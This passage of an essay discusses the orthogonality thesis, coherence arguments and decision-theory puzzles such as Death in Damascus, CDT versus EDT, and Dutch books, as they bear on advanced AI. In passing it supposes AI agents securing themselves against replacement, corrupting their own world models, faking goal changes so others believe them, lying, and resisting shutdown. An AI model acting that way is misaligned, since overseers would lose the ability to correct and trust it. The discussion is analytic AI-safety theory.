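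Arbital makes a further exception for goals that specify the agent's reasoning as well as the result. One example is the goal of making paperclips for some final reason other than valuing paperclips. Someone the aliens pay to make paperclips can easily meet this goal, but an agent that values paperclips for their own sake can't, however many it makes. The comparison with the paid worker works only if it doesn't matter why the agent pursues the result.

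The remaining exceptions are goals that are impossible to achieve, goals that destroy the intelligence that pursues them, and goals that succeed only if somebody predicts that they will fail.

### Goals that nothing can satisfy

Armstrong's first example is an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of the being it would be if it were more intelligent. The logician Kurt Gödel showed that every consistent proof system of a certain kind has a true statement that the system can't prove. Suppose that each version of the agent can prove exactly what some such system proves, and that a smarter version can prove everything a less intelligent one can:

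1. The smarter version can't prove its own Gödel statement.
2. The present version can't prove it either, because the smarter version could then prove it too.
3. If the agent upgrades itself, it becomes the smarter version, but its goal now refers to a version that is smarter still.

The agent therefore fails however intelligent it is. But failing to achieve a goal is different from not having it, and Armstrong notes elsewhere that an agent can have a logically impossible goal. His example is disproving modus ponens (the rule that lets us infer "B" from "A" and "if A, then B") within classical logic. The agent would quickly realise that it had to prove classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally tried to do. By this standard, a brilliant agent could also spend its life working on the Gödel statement.

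Under Armstrong's working definition, an agent has a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. An agent that tries to disprove modus ponens will fail from every starting position. An observer would see only that it always ends up looking for contradictions in logic, and might reasonably conclude that its goal is to look for contradictions rather than to disprove modus ponens.

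Arbital's example of a contradictory goal is to make the number of apples on a table even and odd at the same time. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, every policy has an expected utility of 0. Every policy is therefore best, unlike in the number game, where no option was, and an agent maximizing expected utility may do anything. A little doubt can break the tie. If the agent trying to disprove modus ponens thinks there is a one in a billion chance that classical logic is inconsistent, searching for an inconsistency has a higher expected utility than doing nothing.

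Arbital's thesis is only that agents are as tractable as their goals, which excludes contradictory goals. If aliens offered to pay for making the number of apples both even and odd, nobody could do it, so an agent that failed at this goal would not be a counterexample to the thesis.

### Goals that undermine intelligence

Bostrom notes that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong adds a goal that refers to intelligence indirectly: impressing people who want the agent to be much less efficient. Goals like these may be easy to achieve, but achieving them removes the agent's intelligence. Armstrong also doubts that an agent with the goal of being less efficient would ever have become intelligent.

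Even so, an intelligent agent with such a goal could exist for a while, and it might have reason to stay intelligent. Suppose an agent scores a point for each of the next 100 days on which it is stupid, and its owners will replace it after 10 such days. It scores 10 if it becomes stupid at once, but 70 if it first spends 30 days making sure nobody can replace it.

The agent could also build a clever helper to keep the agent stupid. The helper's goal would be about the agent's intelligence, so the helper would have no reason to give up its own.

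### A goal that requires being underestimated

Suppose an inspection robot's goal is to visit a factory by surprise. Every morning, a forecaster who has read the robot's code publishes the probability that the robot will meet its goal that day. A visit counts as a surprise only if the published probability is below 50%. The robot can therefore succeed only when the forecaster thinks it will probably fail.

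If the robot is certain to visit, no forecast is honest, as with the Covid forecast and the self-defying program.

Randomising helps if the forecaster knows the robot's probability of visiting but can't foresee what it will do on a given day:

| Robot's probability of visiting | Chance of success if forecast is below 50% | Chance of success otherwise | Honest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
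| 30% | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| 49.9% | 49.9% | 0% | 49.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | None |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | None |

A robot that visits with probability 49.9% lets the forecaster be honest and succeeds on almost half of all days. If it visits more often, the result depends on what the forecaster does when it has no honest figure to publish. If the forecaster publishes 100% in that case, the robot has to keep its probability below 50%, and no probability is best, because a slightly higher one is always better. If the forecaster publishes 0%, the robot should visit every day, and it will always succeed. A reflective oracle in the forecaster's place would answer at random, so a robot that visited every day would succeed half the time.

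Randomising does not help if the forecaster can foresee each day's choice. On days when the robot is going to visit, no forecast is honest, and on all other days the robot fails. It can succeed only when the forecaster is wrong.

An intelligent robot could still have this goal. Armstrong's restriction doesn't exclude it, because the goal refers to a prediction about the robot, not to the robot's intelligence. But the difficulty does show a limit to the comparison with the aliens. A human inspector whose visits nobody forecasts could surprise the factory on any day, so the difficulty comes from who is pursuing the goal rather than from the result itself.

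### Does every real agent refer to itself?

The exception for self-reference is arguably much wider than Armstrong suggests. An AI that acts in the physical world is part of that world. If it is powerful, an accurate model of the world has to include it, so a goal about the world is partly about the AI's own machinery. An AI that plays chess, by contrast, is not a piece on the board, so it can pursue any goal within the game without considering itself.

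The argument then tries to show that this machinery limits which goals can work. It pictures the AI as having three parts: a world model that predicts what each plan would lead to, a value function that scores the results, and a search process that looks for the plan with the highest score. Training adjusts the model to reduce its errors, while the search looks for high scores, and the two processes can interfere with each other:

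- If the search is much more capable than the model, it may find a plan that corrupts the model, so that the score is high whatever really happens.
- If the model is much more capable than the search, it may make false predictions that lead the search to choose plans that make them come true.

The value function has to protect the world model to prevent the first problem. According to the argument, this means a sufficiently intelligent agent can't have just any goal.

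The main reply is that an accurate world model is a means to almost any goal. Suppose a paperclip maximiser's present model predicts that running its factory will produce 1,000 paperclips and that corrupting the model will produce none. The agent will run the factory without needing a separate instruction to protect the model. If an agent tampers with its paperclip counter instead, its goal was really a high reading on the counter. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) interpret such cases this way in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*.

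This reply works as long as the agent judges plans by its present model, but it doesn't fully answer the worry about false predictions. A forecaster of traffic jams can lower its expected error by exaggerating, and a world model whose predictions affect what the agent does might lower its error in a similar way. But this would be a problem with how developers trained the model, and it could affect an AI that protects people as easily as one that makes paperclips. Arbital accepts that the thesis would be in doubt if agents found it especially hard to keep pursuing any goal except being nice. Nothing in the argument suggests that self-reference is harder to handle for some ordinary goals than for others.

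The argument also treats a model that includes the agent as if it were a goal that refers to the agent. A paperclip maximiser needs to know about its own hardware, but the hardware matters to its goal only because it affects the number of paperclips.

### Other doubts about the thesis

*Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (Häggström, 2019) looks for weaknesses in the orthogonality thesis and in the related claim that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same means, such as acquiring resources. Its objections draw on self-referential contradictions, physics, moral realism and the messiness of human motivation. Häggström concludes that they warrant caution but are far from decisive.

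The physicist Max Tegmark's objection is that a goal may stop making sense once the agent understands the world better. Miller and colleagues give the example of an AI that wants as many souls as possible to go to heaven and then discovers that heaven does not exist. This differs from the desire to be stupid, which undermines the learning itself.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that a superintelligent AI could reason about ethics better than any human, so it would realise that it should not kill everyone to make paperclips. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that an AI needs some standard for deciding whether to change its goal. If its goal is to maximise paperclips, it will judge any new goal by how many paperclips would result from adopting it, and so will nearly always keep its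 present goal.

Häggström admits that this reply is partly circular, because it assumes that stable final goals of this kind are possible. They might not be if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any such agent that knows them must act on them. Häggström is sceptical that all three conditions hold but does not rule it out. Even if moral truths exist, the thesis could survive, because, as Bostrom points out, an agent might be excellent at planning but lack some other faculty that it needs to understand those truths fully.

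Häggström also considers how many goals an agent that keeps revising its goal could settle on. The agent could settle on almost any goal if the orthogonality thesis is right, and perhaps on only one if the three conditions hold. There might also be several goals it could settle on, and designers could then try to start the AI close to a good one. The most extreme possibility is that there are none, and the agent never stops changing its goal.

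Humans seem closer to that last case than a paperclip maximiser does. Häggström notes that people often don't know what their final goals are, or whether they have any, and try out different ones.

### Goals that other agents can see

An agent usually has good reason to keep its final goal, because a later version of itself with a different goal would do less to achieve the current one. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) mentions exceptions where other agents' actions depend on the agent's goals. For example, an agent may adopt the goal of always honouring contracts because this makes others more willing to deal with it.

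Miller and colleagues develop this idea. Suppose an AI promises to reward Alice if she is nice to it. Her being nice raises the AI's utility by 5, and giving the reward lowers it by 2. Once she has been nice, the AI has nothing to gain by rewarding her. Alice foresees this, so she is not nice, and the AI gets 0. If the AI visibly changes its utility function so that breaking a promise lowers its utility by 10, Alice can trust it. She is nice, the AI rewards her, and it ends up with 3 by its original utility function.

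Acting as the new goal requires while keeping the old one doesn't work, because Alice responds to the goal itself as well as to what the AI does. Changing the goal helps only if she can at least partly observe the change. An AI could show others its code, or let a trusted program read the code and reveal only the utility function. Its behaviour will also reveal something about what it values. The AI would do even better if Alice believed its goal had changed when it hadn't, so she should look for evidence that is hard to fake.

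Being transparent can also leave an AI worse off. Suppose an AI is defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave a castle alone if they know it is strong, destroy it if they know it is weak, and otherwise raid its fields. Let these results be worth 0, −10 and −2 to the AI. If everyone knows that the AI can't lie, even its silence would reveal a weak castle, so it averages −5. If everyone knows that it can lie, the attackers learn nothing from what it says, and it always gets −2.

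Miller and colleagues present such changes of goal as counterexamples to "strong" orthogonality, the claim that nearly any goal can be combined with nearly any level of intelligence in every environment. A smarter agent understands better which changes would benefit it, so its intelligence affects its goal. Miller and colleagues accept "weak" orthogonality, which requires only that each combination be possible in some environment, and say their analysis does not weaken the case that advanced AI is risky. Bostrom had already listed such cases as exceptions to the rule that agents preserve their goals. These cases do not contradict Armstrong's restricted thesis, which is only about which agents can exist.

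Threats can also change goals. Häggström imagines a powerful AI that can read a paperclip maximiser's code and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, the other AI will destroy it, along with every paperclip the other AI finds. If the maximiser obeys, the other AI will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. Obeying leads to more paperclips, so the maximiser rewrites its goal. Häggström notes that the threat works if the maximiser follows CDT or EDT, but apparently not if it follows FDT. A powerful AI that expected the maximiser to refuse would have less reason to threaten it.

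When several agents choose their goals this way, there may be no goal that all of them can share. In one of Miller and colleagues' examples, two agents have to agree how to split $100, or they get nothing. An agent could visibly change its utility function so that it can't bear to accept less than $80. If flexible agents split the money equally with each other, the first agent receives:

| | Other is flexible | Other demands $80 |
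|---|---|---|
| First is flexible | $50 | $20 |
| First demands $80 | $80 | $0 |

An agent gains by demanding $80 if all the others are flexible, and by being flexible if all the others demand $80. In a large population whose members meet in random pairs, the two types do equally well when 60% of agents demand $80. Each agent then averages $32, although each would get $50 if all were flexible. Miller and colleagues suggest that fierce competition might push AIs towards nearly the same utility function, but acknowledge that cases like this could prevent it.

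A series of goal changes can also defeat the goal that motivated the first change. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance, each adopting the goal of making both. They then meet a powerful AI that likes thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. By their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks they could make together outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The former paperclip maximiser has accepted two changes, each an improvement by the goal it had at the time, and now works to eliminate paperclips.

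The paperclip maximiser could have prevented this by adding a rule to its new goal forbidding any later change that would reduce the number of paperclips. But the thumbtack maximiser would then have had less reason to trust it, because the rule would also let it drop thumbtacks whenever doing so produced more paperclips.

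## Arguments that assume a rational agent

The orthogonality thesis leaves open what goals an advanced AI will have. The coherence argument tries to predict how such a system will behave whatever its goals are:

1. An agent that does not behave as if it were maximising expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy. This is a strategy that is worse than another available one in some way the agent cares about, and better in no way.
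2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not follow dominated strategies.
3. They will therefore behave as if they were maximising expected utility.

People who make this argument often add that such systems will pursue their goals forcefully, gather resources and resist shutdown.

The first premise is most plausible for circular preferences. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), by the research group AI Impacts, gives the example of an agent that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple, and will therefore pay to trade in a circle.

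Critics object that no theorem establishes the premise in general. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not imply that an agent who breaks one of its four axioms will follow a dominated strategy. One of the axioms, completeness, requires that for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose an agent can't rank a job in Lisbon against a job in Oslo. If it were indifferent, an extra €100 a year in Lisbon would make it prefer Lisbon, but it still can't rank the two jobs with the extra money. Such an agent might swap the Lisbon job for the Oslo one, and then swap the Oslo job for the Lisbon one at €100 a year less than the original Lisbon salary.

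The agent can avoid being traded into a loss by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down. If it knows which trades are coming and its preferences aren't circular, this rule never makes it act against a preference. The agent avoids the loss even though no utility function describes its preferences. The other theorems that people cite don't show that avoiding such losses requires a utility function, because each one concerns only the agent's beliefs, assumes that the agent can already rank every pair of options, or doesn't mention dominated strategies.

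The conclusion may also be too weak to support the warnings about resources and shutdown. The AI researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that any behaviour maximises expected utility for some utility function. A robot that only twitches on the floor maximises a function that assigns 1 to making exactly those twitches and 0 to anything else.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts this as a point about logic but argues that what matters is which behaviour is likely, and that this depends on what goes on inside the agent. Grace's example is an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for less than the $5 membership offered. An observer could suppose that the assistant likes this sequence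 of purchases. But if it wants its owner to have money and a good membership, both the assistant and its makers have a reason to change how it behaves.

Grace expects such changes to leave an agent with roughly the same goals but less conflict between them, so that it pursues them more effectively. This is plausible for systems that have something like preferences, though it means the argument is about a tendency of unknown strength. According to AI Impacts, an agent will correct itself only if it can detect the inconsistency, stands to lose enough to care, takes the loss as a reason to change, and can alter its own preferences. Grace notes that humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years.

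### Consistent preferences without a stable choice

Even an agent that satisfies all four axioms may have no best action. In the number game, a player can rank every number, and every lottery over numbers, but no number is the best one to name. The man in Damascus has an even simpler preference, to live, but under CDT neither city is a stable choice. The theorem doesn't rule out either problem, because it doesn't guarantee a best option and it takes the odds as fixed.

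A later theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage derives an agent's probabilities, as well as its utilities, from its preferences. Savage represents a decision as a table of acts and states of the world. Lu explains that a state can have the same probability whatever the agent does, as long as the acts don't causally affect the states.

Death's location meets this condition, because Death wrote it in his book weeks ago. But the man's probability for it changes as he makes up his mind, so he has no fixed probability to enter in the table. The man could instead use "Death is right" and "Death is wrong" as the states. Their probabilities stay the same whichever city he favours, and the cities then tie, as they do under EDT. But his choice of city helps cause Death to be right or wrong, so a defender of CDT will reject this table. Choosing the states therefore means taking a side between CDT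 and EDT.

Shah's construction doesn't help either. It would count even a man who keeps changing his mind until Death arrives as maximising utility, because it would assign utility to doing exactly that. The coherence argument can predict what an AI will do only with a further premise, that some action is best given the AI's real goal and its way of calculating expected utility, and that this action stays best.

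### A ticket that pays out on survival

Suppose the man in Damascus can also buy a ticket for $1 that pays $11 if he survives. He had thought there was only a 0.01% chance that he would travel to Aleppo, so he now thinks Death is almost certainly waiting in Damascus. If he follows a simple form of CDT, he doesn't revise this belief while he chooses. He calculates that he has a 99.99% chance of surviving in Aleppo, which makes the ticket worth almost $11 to him, so he buys it and sets off. On the road he realises that Death must have foreseen the journey, and he sells the ticket back for $0.01, losing $0.99.

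More deliberation may not help him. If he thinks about the choice until the two cities seem equally good, he gives himself a 50% chance of surviving, and the ticket still seems to be worth $5.50. Buying it is a mistake only if Death can foresee which city he will then pick, in which case he loses the $0.99 as before. Otherwise he survives half the time and has no reason to sell the ticket for a cent.

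A man who expected to sell the ticket back would see that buying it costs him $0.99, and would refuse. *Dutch-Booking CDT* presents a Dutch book (a set of bets that together guarantee a loss) that he cannot avoid through such foresight. While the man is choosing a city, a bookmaker offers him a bet that costs 1 and pays 3 if he survives. After he has chosen, but before he learns anything new, she offers him 0.5 in return for a promise to pay 3 if he survives. She makes the second offer whether or not he took the first.

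At the tie, the first bet seems to be worth 1.5 and costs 1. The man knows he will accept the second offer in any case, so it gives him no reason to refuse the first, and he accepts both. The two payments of 3 cancel out, and he is 0.5 worse off wherever Death is. If he had accepted only the second bet, he would have been 0.5 better off, because Death would have found him and he would have had nothing to pay.

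He prefers living to dying and more money to less throughout, so these losses don't show that his preferences are incoherent. A follower of EDT with the same preferences would think the ticket worthless from the start and keep the dollar. Only the chance of survival that CDT uses changes between the purchase and the sale, so if anything is at fault, it is the decision rule. A defender of the coherence argument could broaden "coherent" to include the rule, but would then have to settle the dispute between CDT and EDT, which no axiom about preferences does.

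*Dutch-Booking CDT* concludes that causal and evidential expectations should agree for every action the agent has a real chance of taking. A commenter doubts that the argument extends beyond Death in Damascus. Suppose an agent slightly prefers the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged it. A bet large enough to change its choice would also give it a good reason to go right, so going right would no longer be a sign of damage. The reply is to make the bets too small to affect the choice, which in this case reduces the loss to 0.9 millionths of a unit. Another commenter suggests that an agent following CDT might never finish deliberating, in which case it would buy no tickets but would also never leave Damascus.

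### Selling boxes to a predictable buyer

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a similar trap with a much less reliable predictor. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. The seller has already put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer wouldn't take, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. A box the buyer takes therefore contains $3 only a quarter of the time, and buying it loses $0.25 on average. But at least one box always contains $3, so whatever the buyer believes about the prediction, they must think at least one box is at least 50% likely to contain the money. A buyer who follows CDT values that box at $1.50 or more, and so buys it.

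The seller can also make the loss certain. A day before the sale, after making her prediction, she offers to cancel it for $0.20. A buyer who knows that he will follow CDT the next day expects to lose $0.25, so he pays. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

Some defenders of CDT doubt that anyone could predict such a buyer, but the seller needs very little skill. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in a box instead of $3. The buyer then expects at least one box to be worth $1.05 or more, but the box they take is worth only about $0.95 on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. Software can be even easier to predict, because a seller with a copy of a deterministic program can run it before she fills the boxes.

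Tossing an unpredictable coin would protect the buyer, but a buyer who follows CDT never strictly prefers to do so. The seller can also discourage it by emptying both boxes if she sees the buyer toss a coin. Tossing is then worse than buying nothing, and the buyer goes back to picking a box.

In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz denies that CDT recommends buying a box. On his view, CDT recommends an option only if it still looks best at the moment of choice, and a buyer who has settled on a box should expect it to be empty. Buying nothing isn't stable either, since a buyer who has settled on that should expect both boxes to be full. The buyer should therefore stay undecided. If the seller can't predict how the indecision will be resolved, a buyer torn equally between the boxes makes an average profit of $0.50. Such a buyer has no reason to pay the $0.20, and does better than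 a follower of EDT, who buys nothing.

If the seller can foresee how indecision ends, no choice or state of indecision is stable. Schwarz finds it understandable to say that the norms of rationality give no guidance in that case. Paying the $0.20 would be reasonable for someone who expected to foolishly buy a box the next day, much as a gambler might pay to stay out of a casino.

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider two ways to modify CDT. The buyer could follow whichever plan a CDT agent would have committed to in advance. He would then refuse to pay the $0.20 but would still buy a box if that were his only decision. Alternatively, he could consider several sets of probabilities and judge each option by the set that is worst for it, as the infra-Bayesian agents do. Each box is probably empty under at least one set, so he would buy neither. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

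Losing money in one example doesn't prove that a theory is wrong, however. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a game in which EDT earns less than one version of CDT. A player sees how a fair coin landed and publicly announces "up" or "down". A demon who can't see the coin, but has correctly predicted the player's strategy, then guesses how it landed. The player receives:

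| Coin | Announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

Any sensible player announces "up" after heads. After tails, a follower of EDT announces "down", because the demon will have foreseen this and will guess tails, which pays the player 44. Announcing "up" would mean that the demon had learned nothing and guessed at random, which pays an average of 34. But if the player announces "down" after tails, "up" reveals that the coin landed heads, so the player earns only 40 after heads and averages 42 overall. A follower of Gallow's version of CDT announces "up" after both heads and tails, so the demon always has to guess at random and the player averages 127.

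The result would reverse if the prize of 400 were below 60, even though that prize doesn't affect what either theory recommends after tails. Weatherson concludes that followers of EDT can't consistently use their greater winnings in Newcomb's problem as an argument. Oesterheld and Conitzer's case is stronger than a comparison of winnings, because their buyer hands over money he could have kept by not buying.

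A stable choice can also guarantee a loss. In a case of Ahmed's that Schwarz discusses, an agent who presses a button will then accept a bet and lose $0.50 overall. Not pressing gains $0.50 if a predictor expected the agent not to press, and loses $1.50 if she expected the agent to press. An agent who has settled on pressing thinks that not pressing would probably lose $1.50, so it accepts the smaller loss. Not pressing is also stable, because an agent who has settled on it thinks it will probably gain $0.50.

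Weatherson distinguishes four kinds of causal theory by how they handle self-reinforcing choices like this one. A theory that compares the options only by their results when the prediction is correct forbids pressing. Under a theory that adds up each option's results under both predictions, the options tie at −$1 each. A third kind permits either choice, and a fourth makes the answer depend on which way the agent leaned at the start. So only some versions of CDT can lead to the loss.

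### Inferring goals from behaviour

An AI that is meant to serve someone's goals may have to infer them from what the person does. A common method assumes that people choose alone and noisily, taking better options more often but not always. For a choice between heads and tails, the model is

P(heads) = e^(βu(heads)) / (e^(βu(heads)) + e^(βu(tails)))

Here u is the person's utility and β measures how reliably they pick the better option. If someone chooses heads 40% of the time, the model implies that tails is worth 0.41/β more to them.

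This is wrong if the person is Row in the uneven game of Matching Pennies. Row shows heads 40% of the time in equilibrium because of Column's payoffs, and two heads is Row's favourite result. Raising the prize for two heads, with Column still paying for it, makes the error worse:

| Row's prize for two heads | Row shows heads | Inferred value of heads minus tails, if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
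| 2 | 40% | −0.41 |
| 5 | 25% | −1.10 |
| 17 | 10% | −2.20 |

The more Row gains from matching on heads, the more Row seems to dislike heads. More data only strengthens the model's inference that Row prefers tails. After 1,000 rounds with 400 heads, the record favours a preference for tails, rather than indifference, by more than 500 million to one.

A model that accounted for the game would estimate Row's prize for two heads from Column's play instead. If Column shows heads with probability q in equilibrium, then, given Row's other payoffs, that prize is 2/q − 3. When q is 40%, this gives the correct prize of 2.

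But people don't always play the equilibrium. In Goeree and Holt's one-shot game, 96% of Row players chose the action with the largest prize. An AI that assumed equilibrium play would infer that Column gained 24 times as much from winning with Left as from winning with Right, even though the two gains were equal. An AI using the model of noisy solitary choice would correctly infer that Row found the large prize attractive. The AI therefore needs to know how a person plays as well as which game they are playing.

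Problems with no best option cause a different error. If a player in the number game names 99.99, a model built on the assumption that people choose the best available option will imply that she values 99.99 at least as much as 99.999. She may actually prefer 99.999 and have stopped only because she was tired of adding nines.

### Measuring rationality and coherence

Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, call an action perfectly rational if it maximises the true expected reward from the agent's current situation onwards. An action's "rational value loss" is how far it falls short:

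loss = Q*(s, a°) − Q*(s, a)

Here, s is the situation, a is the agent's action, a° is the perfectly rational one, and Q* is the expected total reward from taking an action and then acting optimally. The sum of the losses over a run measures how irrational the agent is. Qian and colleagues compare this sum in training and after deployment. In experiments on two simple simulated tasks, driving a taxi and walking along a cliff, changes in the environment increased the gap between the two. Varying the training environment reduced the gap, as did standard methods for keeping a neural network from becoming too complex.

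These definitions assume that a best action exists. This assumption holds in the settings Qian and colleagues study, where the agent has finitely many actions and what happens next depends only on the current situation and action. The number game has no best action a°, although the loss could still be measured from the upper limit of 100.

The measure can mislead when the environment predicts the policy. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem fills the boxes to match the agent's policy, and the measure is calculated with their contents held fixed. An agent that always takes one box earns $1,000,000 a round but has a loss of $1,000, because it could also have taken the $1,000 in the other box. An agent that always takes both boxes earns only $1,000 a round but has no loss, so it counts as perfectly rational by this measure.

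Predictable play can also have zero loss. In Matching Pennies, always showing heads does as well as tossing a coin when the opponent tosses a fair coin. It does worse only when the opponent starts to respond. Qian and colleagues deliberately judge each action separately and by its true value, whatever the agent believed. An agent with consistent preferences but mistaken beliefs can therefore score badly, so their measure does not test coherence.

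*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's forecasts agree with each other over time. A model is coherent in this sense if its current forecast equals the average, by its own probabilities, of its forecasts after seeing new data. Suppose a model gives rain a 60% chance now, but by its own probabilities its forecast after a barometer reading will average 50%. A bookmaker could buy and sell bets at the model's prices and be certain to profit. The largest share of the model's wealth the bookmaker could be sure of taking is D/(1 + D), where D is the distance between the two forecasts. Here D is 0.1, so the share is about 9%.

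To compare models, Reason and colleagues divided the square of this systematic shift by how much the forecasts vary in response to the data. They then looked at several standard formulas for deciding which data to collect next. These formulas are equivalent for a coherent model, but for every approximate model in the study they led to different choices in a substantial share of decisions. How much harm this did depended mainly on how accurate the model's predictions were.

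This measure of coherence compares only forecasts, so it doesn't presuppose a best action. Reason and colleagues also define "action coherence", which holds if replacing the current forecast with the expected future one doesn't change the chosen action. Action coherence requires the formula to pick an action, with some rule for breaking ties. This requirement is reasonable when the options are a finite list of experiments, but the number game would fail it.

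Coherent forecasts don't guarantee a stable choice either. If the man in Damascus is certain that Death will find him, and expects to be just as certain tomorrow, his forecasts of his own survival agree. Under CDT, he will still want to go to whichever city he is not about to choose.
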